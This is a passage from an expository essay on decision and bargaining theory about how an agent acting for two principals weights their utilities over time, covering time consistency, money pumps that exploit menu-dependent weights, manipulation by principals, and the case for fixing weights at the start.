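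The original plan is still acceptable to Ann on Tuesday, although a fresh bargain would select a different one. The plan gives her nothing more, but that is no worse than her fallback of 0. If she could get 0.2 elsewhere, she would prefer to leave. Hoof (2020), in *On a class of linear-state differential games*, calls an agreement subgame individually rational if it always remains at least as good as the fallback for everyone, and time consistent if renegotiating later reproduces it.

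*Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2001) and *Cooperative differential games with transferable payoffs* (2018) both use "time consistency" to mean that players would still rather cooperate than go it alone. A theorem that guarantees "time consistency" may therefore show only that no player will leave the agreement. That is valuable for countries in a treaty, but it does not rule out dynamic inconsistency.

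### Spreading payments over time

If Ann and Ben can pay each other in money that both value equally, they can keep the efficient plan. On Monday Ann receives effort worth 3 and pays Ben 1.5. On Tuesday Ben receives effort worth 3 and pays Ann 1.5. A fresh bargain on Tuesday would change nothing, because the Nash solution with payments divides Tuesday's 3 equally, as the plan does.

Under Petrosyan's general method, each player receives at each stage the difference between what the chosen rule assigns them from that stage on and what it will assign them from the next stage on. The remaining payments then always match what the rule would assign if applied again. In his lecture's example, which has four players and five stages, the players earn 12 in total, or 3 each, if everyone cooperates to the end. But at each of the first four stages, a different player could stop cooperating and secure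 5.

The example uses the Shapley value, which gives each player their average contribution over all the orders in which a group could form. At the first stage, it assigns 6.75 to player 1 and 1.75 to each of the others. At the second stage, when player 2 can break off, it assigns about 1.58 to player 1, 5.42 to player 2, and 2.5 each to players 3 and 4. So player 1 receives the difference of 5.17 at the first stage, with player 2 paying 3.67 and players 3 and 4 paying 0.75 each. When each player can break off, the others still owe that player more than 5.

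This method is efficient and reproduces the agreement, but it relies on money. Player 2 has to pay 3.67 before receiving anything, and the 12 arrives only at the end, so somebody must provide credit. The players also need a currency that they all value at the same rate, and that rate has to come from outside their preferences.

Petrosyan and Yeung give a version that requires no payments between players and only changes when each player receives their own payoff. At every moment, a player receives an equal instalment of their total gain from cooperation, plus compensation for the current fall in their fallback. The player's remaining payoff is then always worth at least as much as their fallback. This requires a payoff that someone can hold back and deliver later, which is possible for profits but harder for something like clean air. The method keeps the agreement acceptable throughout, but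 a new bargain might still produce a different one.

### Letting the weights vary

When principals cannot make payments, their weights can be adjusted instead. In *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Yeung and Petrosyan let the players choose new weights at every stage so that the agreed principle, such as the Nash solution, always holds for the rest of the game. The solution is worked out backwards from the last stage, so the players foresee the later weights when they choose the earlier ones.

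Their main example has two partners who invest in a shared stock of capital over three periods. In each period, each partner receives a benefit proportional to the stock and bears a cost proportional to the square of their own investment. The partners maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs, with weights that add up to 1. The lower a partner's weight, the less their costs count and the more they have to invest. If either partner's weight is too low, that partner would do better alone.

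Yeung and Petrosyan give a numerical example in which costs and benefits change from period to period. They report the following limits for the first partner's weight, and the partners use the midpoint.

| Period | Lowest acceptable weight | Highest acceptable weight | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.435 | 0.545 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.655 | 0.60 |

The three intervals do not overlap, so no constant weight keeps both partners willing to cooperate. In the last period, the partners would invest 0.71 and 0.48 if they worked alone. With the midpoint weight they invest 1.34 and 1.02, which leaves the first partner 0.76 better off than working alone and the second 1.22 better off. If they kept the weight of 0.49 from the first period, the first partner would have to invest 1.71 and would end up 0.98 worse off than alone.

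Changing the weights keeps both partners cooperating but makes the outcome less efficient. The ratio of the first partner's weight to the second's is 0.96 in period 1 and 1.52 in period 3, the last. The partners could raise the first partner's payoff by one small unit in period 1, which would lower the second's by 0.96, and then lower the first's by one unit in period 3, which would raise the second's by 1.52. The first partner would break even and the second would gain 0.56, which they could share. The same kind of swap revealed the loss in the coin-toss example. Yeung and Petrosyan accept that the solution is fully Pareto efficient only if the weights stay constant, and call the sacrifice of efficiency "a practical way out".

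Bargaining again at every step makes sense if the parties would otherwise stop cooperating. But if the principals cannot leave, a constant weight is feasible, and an agent that bargains again would be giving up joint gains to prevent a departure that could not happen.

### Bargaining only over the present

In *Recursive Nash bargaining over a productive asset*, Sorger (2006) uses a solution in which the players bargain again in every period. They bargain only over current actions and take the results of future bargains as given. If they fail to agree, talks resume in the next period. Nobody departs from the plan, because it already includes the results of every later bargain.

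In the two-day example, Ann and Ben foresee on Monday that they will split Tuesday's effort equally, whatever happens on Monday. That leaves only Monday's effort to bargain over, and they split it equally too. The result is (2, 2), which is worse for both than the original (3, 3). An agent that naively expects to keep its plan ends up at (3.5, 1.5), which is at least Pareto optimal. Foresight makes the agent consistent here, but it also causes the Pareto loss. Recursive Nash bargaining is typically inefficient in this way, because principals cannot compensate each other for a concession today by promising one tomorrow.

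The outcome depends on how long a breakdown would last. If a failure on Monday would cost Ann and Ben Tuesday's effort as well, Monday's bargain has to account for the whole remaining game. The Nash solution then gives Ann all of Monday, and the result is (3.5, 1.5). Hoof showed more generally in 2017 that, in a model where any deviation ends cooperation for good, the Nash solution is dynamically stable and leads to Pareto-efficient actions.

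Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí (2021), in *A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting*, extend Sorger's solution to continuous time. If talks fail, the players stop cooperating only for an instant, because new talks can begin at once. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency*, compares this procedure with an earlier one by the same group, in which a breakdown is permanent. Under the earlier procedure, every player always does at least as well as they would without cooperation, but the threat of a permanent breakdown is hard to believe if the players could reopen talks. The threat of a momentary breakdown is credible, but a player may end up worse off than under permanent non-cooperation.

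An agent that could bind itself to refuse to reopen talks could more simply commit to the original plan, which gives Ann and Ben 3 each.

Castañer and colleagues also allow the players to discount the future at different rates, which can lead the agent to abandon a plan even when the weights appear constant. Suppose Ann values a benefit half as much for every year she has to wait, while Ben does not mind waiting. A plan made today gives Ann's utility two years from now a quarter of the weight it would have today. If the agent measures the delay from the new date once those two years have passed, it restores her full weight and departs from the plan. Marín-Solano notes that foreseeing these reversals and planning around them can leave the players with a lower total than not cooperating.

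### Games in which the weights stay put

In some games repeated bargaining does no harm. Marín-Solano considers countries whose emissions add to a common stock of pollution. Each country's benefit grows with the logarithm of its emissions, and its damage is proportional to the stock. For example, an inland country and a coastal one that suffers twice as much damage would emit 1 and 0.5 without an agreement, in suitable units. With equal weights each would emit 1/3, and the inland country would be worse off than without an agreement. Under the Nash solution the inland country emits 0.59 and the coastal country 0.20, and they gain about 0.18 and 0.52 respectively, in units of payoff per year. Weights are inversely proportional to gains, so the inland country's weight is about 2.9 times the coastal country's.

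The current stock of pollution affects each country's payoff by the same amount with or without an agreement. The gains from an agreement therefore don't depend on the stock, so the countries would reach the same agreement whenever they bargained.

Hoof (2020) proves more generally that, in a class of games where the state enters linearly, any agreement acceptable at the start remains acceptable and survives renegotiation if the players may agree only on constant actions. The restriction loses nothing in the pollution example, where constant emissions are efficient anyway. It could cause large losses if damage rose steeply with the stock of pollution, since the countries could not agree to cut emissions as it grew.

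Marín-Solano also solves a class of games with quadratic payoffs. When breakdown is permanent, each player's gain is proportional to the square of the state, so all the weights change by the same factor and their ratios stay constant. This is partly why these models are easier to solve. When costs and benefits change between periods, as they do for Yeung and Petrosyan's two partners, the ratio of the weights changes and consistency again conflicts with efficiency.

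## How the recomputation can be exploited

Anyone who can change the agent's options can change its weights, and may be able to profit from doing so. The standard scheme is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, retells the original example from 1955. Mr S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. His department head charges him $25 for each move to a post he likes better. After three moves he is back where he started and $75 poorer.

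Unlike Mr S., Ann and Ben's agent does not have cyclic preferences, because it has a clear favourite among a, b, c and d and another among a, b and c. An exploiter can still pump it by changing the available options between trades.

### Offering d and withdrawing it

Suppose the agent uses range normalisation and holds b = (5, 9). It can swap what it holds for any other option on the menu, but each swap takes a fee of 0.1 from Ann and 0.1 from Ben. The menu always includes b, a = (10, 6) and c = (0, 10), and the exploiter decides whether it also includes d = (4, 0). Ann's range is 10 either way. The scores below use ranges computed before fees, but including the fees leads to the same choices.

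| Stage | Ben's range | If the agent stays | If the agent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. d on offer | 0 to 10 | b: (5, 9), score 1.40 | a: (9.9, 5.9), score 1.58 |
| 2. d gone | 6 to 10 | a: (9.9, 5.9), score 0.965 | b: (4.8, 8.8), score 1.18 |
| 3. d on offer again | 0 to 10 | b: (4.8, 8.8), score 1.36 | a: (9.7, 5.7), score 1.54 |
| 4. d gone again | 6 to 10 | a: (9.7, 5.7), score 0.895 | b: (4.6, 8.6), score 1.11 |

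The agent swaps every time. After two swaps it holds b again, and Ann and Ben are each 0.2 worse off than if it had done nothing. After ten rounds they have (3, 7). The pump continues as the losses mount, because past fees lower the value of every option equally and so don't affect the comparison.

The exploiter could charge much more than 0.1. When d is available, the agent weights Ann's and Ben's utility equally. Moving from b to a raises their total by 2, so the agent would pay almost 1 from each. Without d, a unit of Ben's utility counts two and a half times as much as a unit of Ann's, and the agent would pay about 0.71 from each to move back to b. The exploiter could therefore take about 1.7 from each principal in one round.

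An agent with fixed equal weights pays only for the first swap, which raises the total from 14 to 15.8. When d becomes unavailable, swapping back would lower the total to 13.6, so the agent keeps a. If its weights were fixed in the ratio 0.4, the ratio that range normalisation gives without d, it would keep b and pay nothing. No fixed positive weights would lead the agent to complete the full round, because each swap it accepts must raise the same weighted total, and b minus two fees has a lower total than b.

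The first swap leaves Ben 3.1 worse off and the second leaves Ann 5.1 worse off, so giving each principal a veto would stop the pump, but it would also block every other change that either of them disliked. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes a married couple with shared assets who are in a similar position. Of three options, the wife ranks *y* first, *x* second and *z* last, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. If each can trade without asking the other, an exploiter can charge the wife a fee to swap *x* for *y*, then the husband to swap *y* for *z*, then the wife to swap *z* for *x*. Neither spouse has circular preferences. Ann and Ben have only one agent, but it behaves rather like the couple, because it favours Ann's choice when d is on the menu and Ben's when it isn't.

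### What the exploiter needs

The exploiter must control whether d is available, be able to supply a in exchange for b and later b in exchange for a, and have a way to charge both principals. It never has to hand over d, because the agent would not choose it, but the agent must believe that the exploiter could supply it.

The exploiter only needs to know, or guess, that the agent rescales utilities to fit the menu, and to find an option that, like d, is so bad for Ben that adding it reverses the agent's choice. It can look for one by trial and error, watching whether the agent becomes willing to swap. Under mean-to-best normalisation it wouldn't need a new option, since listing option a three times has the same effect.

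If d is a bluff, though, the pump shows little about the agent's rule. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because someone who knows more than the agent can exploit it however rational it is. In the repeated version, an agent that knows d will come back tomorrow can reasonably count it among the outcomes still open to it, in which case Ben's range stays at 10 and the agent keeps a. It returns to b only when d is gone for good. An exploiter can therefore collect fees in a single round even if the agent knows the set-up, but to collect them repeatedly it needs an agent that counts only the options available at the moment or doesn't expect d to return.

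### Agents that look ahead

Whether a single round works depends on how the agent plans. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were its last. A naive agent looks at the whole tree and picks the plan it now likes best, without checking whether it will stick to it. Both kinds pay twice. The naive agent plans to swap to a and stay there, but abandons that plan when d disappears.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices, starting from the last one and working backwards. Ann and Ben's agent would see that if it swaps to a today, it will swap back tomorrow and end up with (4.8, 8.8). By today's weights, that is worse than (5, 9), so it keeps b and loses nothing.

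Foresight stops the original pump too. Suppose you hold *x* and will be offered *y*, then *z*, then *x*, each for a small fee. Trading ends if you refuse an offer. You prefer each offer to what you would hold at that point. You would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave you with *x* minus three fees. Assuming you would rather have *y* minus one fee, you refuse the second offer, so you can safely accept the first. Rabinowicz found that a more persistent exploiter defeats this defence. If the exploiter repeats any offer you refuse, for three rounds in all, you will accept whatever is offered in the last round. If you refuse an earlier offer, you only finish one step further back in the circle, with an option you like less. So you accept all three offers and finish with *x* minus three fees.

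Repeatedly offering a would not work against Ann and Ben's agent. The agent knows that it will end up with b once d is gone, so it would do better to keep b and avoid the fees.

But by today's equal weights, a is worth 16 in total and b only 14. The agent keeps b only because it expects that it would swap back from a, so it would pay for something that stopped it from swapping back. Taking 1 unit from each principal lowers the total by 2, so the agent would accept charges of up to 1 unit from each, including the swap fee. If the charges came to 0.9 each, Ann and Ben would get (9.1, 5.1). An agent that swapped to a and stayed there would get them (9.9, 5.9).

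An exploiter can use this willingness to pay to build a pump that works even on an agent with foresight. Say the agent already holds a, and d is on offer today. The exploiter announces that d will be withdrawn tomorrow and that the agent may then swap a for b free of charge. The exploiter also offers to end all trading today in exchange for 0.9 from each principal. The agent foresees that if trading continues, it will take b tomorrow. By today's weights, b is worth 14 and a minus the payment is worth 14.2, so the agent pays, leaving Ann and Ben with (9.1, 5.1). They would have kept (10, 6) if the agent had refused both the deal to end trading and the swap.

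Elga and Gustafsson (2026) use a pump with this structure in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. They consider people who would rather bet on known odds than unknown ones. They first prove, under weak assumptions, that such a person will sometimes prefer X to Y while knowing that this preference will reverse whatever they learn next. Their second step is that anyone who foresees such a reversal will pay a small penalty to lock in X before the news arrives, though they could have kept X for free by declining every offer. Only the second step matters for Ann and Ben's agent, whose preference reverses because an option disappears rather than because it learns something. Elga and Gustafsson also give a version for naive and myopic agents, who trade a slightly improved Y for X and then X for plain Y. Ann and Ben's agent similarly switched from b to a and back.

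Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump exploits circular preferences. Suppose you hold A, and you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The exploiter first offers to end the trading and let you keep A if you pay a little. If you refuse, it offers to swap A for B, and if you refuse that, it offers to swap A for C. You would accept C at the last step, since you prefer it to A. At the second step you would therefore accept B, which you prefer to C. So at the first step you are choosing between B and A minus a small payment, and you pay because you still prefer A minus the payment to B.

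A well-known weakness of such predictions is that they often assume an agent would go on trusting its own rationality even after acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) argue in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that this worry does not arise when each recommended choice ends the decision problem. The pump that sells the agent protection from itself meets this condition, because the trading ends as soon as the agent pays.

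A sophisticated agent can also lose without any payment. Jaffray (2013) gives an example in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* with a fair coin and an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. After the toss, the agent can bet on red, whose odds it knows, or take a bet with a small bonus, on black after heads or on yellow after tails. It dislikes unknown odds, so it would bet on red either way. Before the toss, however, it can commit to a single bet that wins on heads and black or on tails and yellow, with half the bonus. The coin makes the chance of winning exactly one third, the same as for red, so the agent takes this bet for the half bonus. It could have won in the same cases with the full bonus by waiting and then betting on black after heads or yellow after tails. Whatever happens, it gets less than it could have had, because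 it didn't trust itself to make those later bets.

### Is the pump a reason to change the rule?

One objection is that exploiters are rare and easy to turn away. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis's reply in the related case of bets that guarantee a loss. Lewis thought the danger of meeting a swindler was beside the point, because someone who accepts such bets has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction", which is irrational even if nobody takes advantage of it. Gustafsson also holds that the likelihood of meeting an exploiter is irrelevant, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on your luck.

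Ann and Ben's agent values the same transaction in two ways. Before fees, moving from b to a changes its score by +0.2 when d is on offer and by −0.25 when d is not. These values may not contradict each other. Someone who believes that a fair compromise depends on the menu will say that the agent is answering two different questions. Levy makes a related point with an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome, because staying at home looks cowardly only when the alternative is the mountains. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome. His circular preferences between pairs do not force him into a choice he will regret, so a money pump needs more than odd-looking choices from separate menus.

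*On money pumps* supports this caution by proving that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Violating property α therefore does not by itself make an agent exploitable. Range normalisation makes an agent exploitable because an outsider can reverse its preference between two available options and then reverse it back.

Rabinowicz accepts that foresight does not protect people with circular preferences from exploitation, but denies that this alone proves them irrational. Suppose you have good reason to expect that somebody will brainwash you tomorrow into being too sceptical about some claim. A bookmaker can sell you bets on it today and buy them back for less tomorrow, leaving you with a certain loss, even though your beliefs today may still be reasonable. Rabinowicz judges an attitude by whether it is well founded as well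 as by whether it is advantageous.

Ann and Ben don't need to settle that question. They employ the agent for what it gets them, and a rule may be a reasonable account of fairness and still lose them 0.2 each per round. How often such losses occur matters to them, and the losses can occur without a swindler. Suppose d is a hotel that repeatedly sells out and then has cancellations. An agent that recomputes its weights each time will switch its booking back and forth and pay a change fee for each switch.

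In the coin example, the principals lose out even without fees or repeated changes of menu. An agent that bargains again after the toss gives each principal 1 in expectation instead of 1.5. Dividing the effort equally without looking at the coin is also worth 1 to each, so bargaining again wastes all the value of the information. An agent that equalises gains does worse, because it expects 0.75 for each principal if it looks and 1 if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to 0.25 from each of them to avoid finding out. Jaffray calls this a negative price of information and counts it, along with money pumps, as a case of choosing a strategy that another one beats whatever happens. For Ann and Ben, the comparison is between expected utilities at the start, but both would still want the agent to avoid the payment.

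Gustafsson warns against treating every forgone gain as a sign of irrationality. Suppose you get an endless series of offers, each adding to your money, but accepting all of them would leave you with less than you started with. However sensible your preferences are, you have to stop somewhere and pass up a sure gain. Gustafsson's argument therefore rests on paying for what you could have kept for free. In the endless series, no plan is best because every stopping point is worse than a later one. In the coin example, the agent can carry out a plan that both principals prefer at the start to bargaining again, so it has no such excuse for abandoning that plan.

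### Principals who change the menu

The principals have the strongest reasons to influence the agent's weights, and they may also have the best opportunities. With all four options available, the agent picks a and Ben gets 6. If Ben destroys d, the agent picks b and Ben gets 9. He loses nothing by destroying d, because it is his worst option and the agent would never have chosen it. Ann wants d to stay available, because she gets 10 with it and 5 without it.

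Ben would give up almost 3 units to get rid of d, and Ann almost 5 to bring it back. If Ben spends 2 on destroying it and Ann then spends 4 on replacing it, each has acted sensibly given what had happened so far. The agent chooses a, as it would have at the start, but Ann and Ben are left with (6, 4) instead of (10, 6), before subtracting any fees for swapping.

Ann can use any option that widens Ben's range enough without widening hers, not just d, so she has a reason to invent something he would hate. Ben can do the same to her. If d is on the menu and he adds an option worth −7 to Ann and between 0 and 10 to him, her range grows to 17, the ratio of her weight to his falls to 0.59, and the agent switches to b. Ann can then look for something even worse for Ben. Neither wants the agent to carry out any of these options, but having them on the menu is dangerous if the agent ever makes a mistake.

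Hiding an option works as well as destroying it. If only Ben knows about d, he can choose not to mention it. The agent might find hidden options by searching for them, but searching won't help when Ben has destroyed an option openly, because the agent's information is already correct.

Computing the ranges over Pareto-optimal options only would make d useless to both Ann and Ben, but they would then compete over other options. In the earlier menu with e = (12, 4), an agent using that rule chooses b while c is available and a once c is gone, so Ann gains 5 by destroying c, Ben's favourite. The Nash solution with a fixed disagreement point gives nobody a reason to destroy an option that the solution doesn't use. It can still reward someone for destroying the chosen option, as when Ben's payoff rose from 0.7 to 0.75 after good options disappeared. Fixed weights have the same weakness, because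 Ben gains by destroying a if the agent is about to choose it.

### Refusing an improvement

A principal may also turn down something that would help everyone if it would weaken their position in a later bargain. Suppose Ann and Ben's disagreement point is the service contract worth (4, 0), and they will soon apply the Nash solution, which gives a = (10, 6). Before they do, the supplier offers a contract worth (5, 5). Both would be better off under it while they negotiate, but it would become the new disagreement point, and the Nash solution would change to a lottery between a and b worth about (8.3, 7). If the interim is short, Ann will refuse the better contract, because accepting it would reduce her payoff in the final agreement by about 1.7 units.

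The effect can be far larger under rules that add up rescaled utilities. Armstrong proposed one such rule, the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 where that party completely controls the other's decisions, and maximises the sum. A party with little to offer gets a low weight because the other party gains little by controlling it.

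Suppose Alice has 10 units of some resource and Carol has 9, and each values every unit equally. Controlling Carol's decisions would bring Alice 9 more units, so Alice's weight is 1/9. Carol's is likewise 1/10. The weighted sum is highest if Alice gets all 19 units. Suppose that before they bargain, Alice can accept a windfall of 1 unit for herself and 3 for Carol. They would then have 11 and 12 units, their weights would be 1/12 and 1/11, and Carol would get all 23 units. So Alice gets 19 units if she refuses the windfall and nothing if she accepts it.

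Setting the disagreement point before the windfall arrives would remove this reason to refuse. The parties would have to do this before they knew whom it would help, because afterwards Carol would have good reason to object.

### Lying about utilities

In all these cases the agent knows exactly what its principals want. A principal can also manipulate the agent by misreporting their utilities, sometimes with the same result. If Ben says d is worth 5 to him, the agent calculates his range as 5 instead of 10 and picks b, just as it would if he had destroyed d.

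In the tariff talks, the candidate country gained by understating its aversion to risk. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argues that the problem can be much worse. An outcome is admissible if it is better for both parties than the disagreement point. A party that knows the other's utilities can turn any admissible outcome into the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution by claiming that the other admissible outcomes are no better for it than the disagreement point. The same trick works on the Mutual Worth solution, which has a slightly wider set of admissible outcomes.

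Suppose the disagreement point is (4, 0) and Ben wants b instead of a. If he claims that a is worth −1 to him, a is ruled out as a sure outcome, but the Nash solution could still choose a lottery between a and b in which a has a 35% chance. To get b for certain, Ben has to claim that a is worth −36 or less. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is slightly harder to exploit, because the liar must also appear to have a high aspiration. Armstrong's method is to pretend to love some outcome that the other party hates. This keeps the liar's aspiration high, and the hated outcome will never be the agreement.

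If both parties lie like this, they usually end up at the disagreement point. Ben rules out option a, Ann rules out option b, and they get (4, 0), although option a would have given them (10, 6).

Under random dictatorship, a coin decides whose favourite option the agent carries out, so neither principal can gain by misreporting their favourite. But Ann and Ben would then get an even gamble between a and c, worth (5, 8), when a lottery between a and b could have given them (6, 8.4).

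Lying and changing the menu call for different precautions. Checking reported utilities against the principals' past behaviour might expose Ben's claim about a, but it can't stop him from destroying d, which involves no lie. If the agent set its weights before Ben destroyed d and doesn't recompute them, destroying d gains him nothing, but a lie he told when the agent set the weights would still work.

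## Keeping the initial weights

If recomputing the weights causes reversals, the obvious remedy is for the agent to set them once, at the start, and use them for every later choice, however its options change.

### Why a fixed sum never upsets a plan

Suppose Ann, Ben and the agent agree on all probabilities, and the agent updates its own by the ordinary rule of conditional probability. It ranks plans by the expected value of W = w_A U_A + w_B U_B, with positive weights that never change. Let *P* be a plan with the highest expected value at the start, and let *n* be a situation that the agent has a probability *q* > 0 of reaching if it follows *P*. Then

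E(W | *P*) = *q* · E(W | *P*, *n* occurs) + (1 − *q*) · E(W | *P*, *n* does not occur).

Now suppose that at *n* the agent finds a continuation that is better than the rest of *P* by δ. At the start, it could have chosen a plan that matches *P* except after *n*, where it uses the better continuation. That plan would have the same second term and a first term larger by *q*δ, so its expected value would be higher than that of *P*. This is impossible, because *P* was the best plan. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to leave its plan, though it may be indifferent, in which case it needs a rule for keeping to the plan.

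The second term doesn't affect the comparison because expected utility is a sum, so the value of a continuation doesn't depend on what would have happened elsewhere. Many people's preferences lack this property. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. You draw from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize, while a white ball lets you choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. People typically plan to take the certain million if the orange prize is also $1 million, and to gamble if it is nothing. Once they have drawn a white ball, they can't win the orange prize in either version. If they then judge the choice on its own, they will break their plan in one version or the other.

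An agent that applies the Nash solution again after a coin toss is in a similar position.

Fixed positive weights also rule out money pumps, such as the one that moved the agent back and forth between a and b. They rule out ex ante Pareto losses too, because any plan that was better for both principals would have had a higher total.

Fixed weights don't make the agent fair. The proof works equally well if Ann's weight is a thousand times Ben's. Even with equal weights, if an hour of the agent's time is always worth 1.1 to Ann and 1 to Ben, the agent will spend every hour on Ann and never have a reason to reconsider.

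### Committing to weights or to a plan

Committing to weights is different from committing to a plan. An agent with fixed weights can recalculate the best plan in every situation and get the same answer, because it is always maximizing the same weighted sum. It never has to act against its current ranking. An agent that commits to a plan can choose that plan by any rule, including the Nash solution, but must then carry it out even when reapplying the rule would give a different plan.

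In situations the plan covers, both agents do the same thing, provided that the plan maximises the weighted sum under those weights and that ties are broken in the plan's favour. Tie-breaking matters in Diamond's example, where an agent with equal weights is indifferent between the two citizens even after the coin toss, so it has to remember the plan to know who should get the good.

The two commitments differ when something arises that the plan doesn't cover. With a disagreement point of (2, 8), Ann and Ben's Nash solution was b = (5, 9), which any ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's between 1/5 and 3/5 supports. Suppose an unexpected option worth (8, 7.8) becomes available. Compared with b, Ann would gain 3 and Ben would lose 1.2, so the agent should take the option if the ratio is above 0.4 and refuse it if the ratio is lower. If the agent recorded only "take b", it has no instruction for this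 case. Recording a ratio would have given it one, but the original bargain gave it no reason to record 1/2 instead of 1/3.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended committing to plans, which he called resolute choice. Lotito illustrates it with someone who prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This person holds a ticket that has a 34% chance of leading to a choice between the certain $2,400 and the gamble, and otherwise pays nothing. They can exchange it now for a ticket that pays $2,401 with 34% probability and $1 otherwise.

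They most want to keep the ticket and gamble, which gives a 33% chance of $2,500. A naive person keeps the ticket, intending to gamble, but takes the certain $2,400 when the time comes. A sophisticated person foresees this and exchanges the ticket. A resolute person keeps it and gambles as planned, although they would have taken the $2,400 if they had faced the same choice without having made a plan.

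McClennen gives up separability, which requires an agent to choose at each point as if the rest of the decision tree were a new problem. A resolute version of Ann and Ben's agent would pass up d = (4, 0) and then book a = (10, 6) as planned, even though range normalisation over only a, b and c = (0, 10) ranks b first.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that possibilities that are gone can still affect a choice, since a risk someone has already borne doesn't become irrelevant just because it is over. Lotito quotes him as describing such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed". In Machina's best-known example, a parent tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat. The child who loses can't fairly demand another toss, having already had a chance.

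Trautmann and Wakker's *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (2010) applies this to a game in which a random device offers a whole pie to either a responder or a passive player. The responder can refuse the result, and then neither gets anything. A responder who has lost the draw may accept the result because they had an even chance of winning. But Trautmann and Wakker also report that people often judge the procedure before a draw and the outcome after it. They therefore expect many people to be dynamically inconsistent about fairness, though in 2010 they knew of no study that had tested this directly.

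Another toss would also make the first unfair. Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if the parent tosses again after Ann wins, Ben's overall chance becomes three quarters and Ann's one quarter. They argue that a fair chance can be a benefit in itself, and that the decision maker takes this benefit away by ignoring the result. They also consider a harder case, in which a third person could use the good slightly better than either party to the toss. Giving it to the third person after the toss would be more efficient, but a decision maker who values fair chances still has a reason to give it to the winner. On this view, an agent that looks ahead can correctly expect to keep its plan.

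Bradley and Stefánsson do not think an agent should stick to every plan. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may choose a bet and then learn something that makes its odds less certain. Sticking to the bet would preserve no lasting benefit and would mean ignoring relevant information.

In the coin example, Machina's argument gives the agent a good reason to keep its plan. Ben gets nothing in state 1, but he had an even chance of a utility of 3. The argument doesn't apply when d disappears, because d was never going to happen under the plan, and Ben received no chance of anything in return for the lower weight that d gave him. It does apply if d's availability was uncertain and the agent planned the compromise f = (8, 7.6) for both cases. Without d, Ben would now prefer that the agent recalculate and give him 9, but the plan also protected him from getting only 6 if d had been available.

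### The starting moment

Two agents work for Ann and Ben, and both can now choose a, b or c. The first fixed its weights when d was also available, so it weights Ann and Ben equally and chooses a. The second started after d had gone, so it fixed Ann's weight at 0.4 of Ben's and chooses b. The principals, their tastes and the remaining options are the same, so it is hard to explain to Ben why he should get 6 from the first agent and 9 from the second.

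A defender of fixed weights can reply that history often makes this sort of difference. Two people with the same income and savings may have different debts because they made different agreements. This reply is good if Ben agreed to the equal weights, perhaps in return for something else, but much weaker if d just happened to be available when the agent started work.

Ann and Ben also have reason to fight over the starting date. If Ben can delay the agent's appointment until d has gone, he gains 3 and Ann loses 5. If the agent has already been appointed, he can get the same result by dismissing it once d has gone and appointing an identical one. Fixing the weights removes the incentive to destroy options only if nobody can restart the agent.

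Recomputing the weights avoids this objection, since agents with the same options always make the same choice, but it brings back the reversals. An agent can avoid both problems only if it would have used the same ratio whether it started with four options or with three. More generally, the options available at the start can help determine the ratio only as part of a larger reference set that all the agents share.

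### The choice of reference set

Peitler and Schlag motivate a larger reference set with an example from the economist David Pearce. Of five kindergarten children, four would get 1,001 toys each under policy x and 1,000 under policy y. The fifth would die of an illness under x and be cured under y. Range normalisation over x and y alone favours x by four to one, because it gives the loss of one toy the same weight as the loss of a life. If the reference set also contains outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one toy becomes a tiny part of their ranges and the method strongly favours y. These outcomes are informative even if nobody can bring them about.

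The reference set can change ordinary policy decisions too. In Peitler and Schlag's monopolist example, a seller with no production costs serves students and adults. A policymaker must decide whether to let the seller charge the two groups different prices. Consumer surplus is the most buyers are willing to pay, minus what they do pay.

| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
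| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total in dollars | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Sum of scores, normalised over the two policies | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of scores, normalised over all possible prices | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The last two rows assume equal numbers of students and adults. The single price is better when measured in dollars, the policies tie when the policymaker normalises over the current menu, and separate prices are better when it normalises over the whole setting.

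For two principals, Peitler and Schlag's theorem supports the wider calculation only if there are at least eight possible alternatives. With fewer than five, other rules also satisfy their axioms, so the theorem does not support any particular way of weighting Ann and Ben over a, b, c and d alone. They also warn that a planner who can choose the reference set freely can justify nearly any decision.

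For an agent that faces a decision tree, the set of all its plans is a natural choice of options from which to compute the initial weights. Having more plans doesn't necessarily make the calculation harder. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends the axiom about redundant alternatives to choices under uncertainty, so that people's preferences about redundant acts don't affect how society ranks the other acts.

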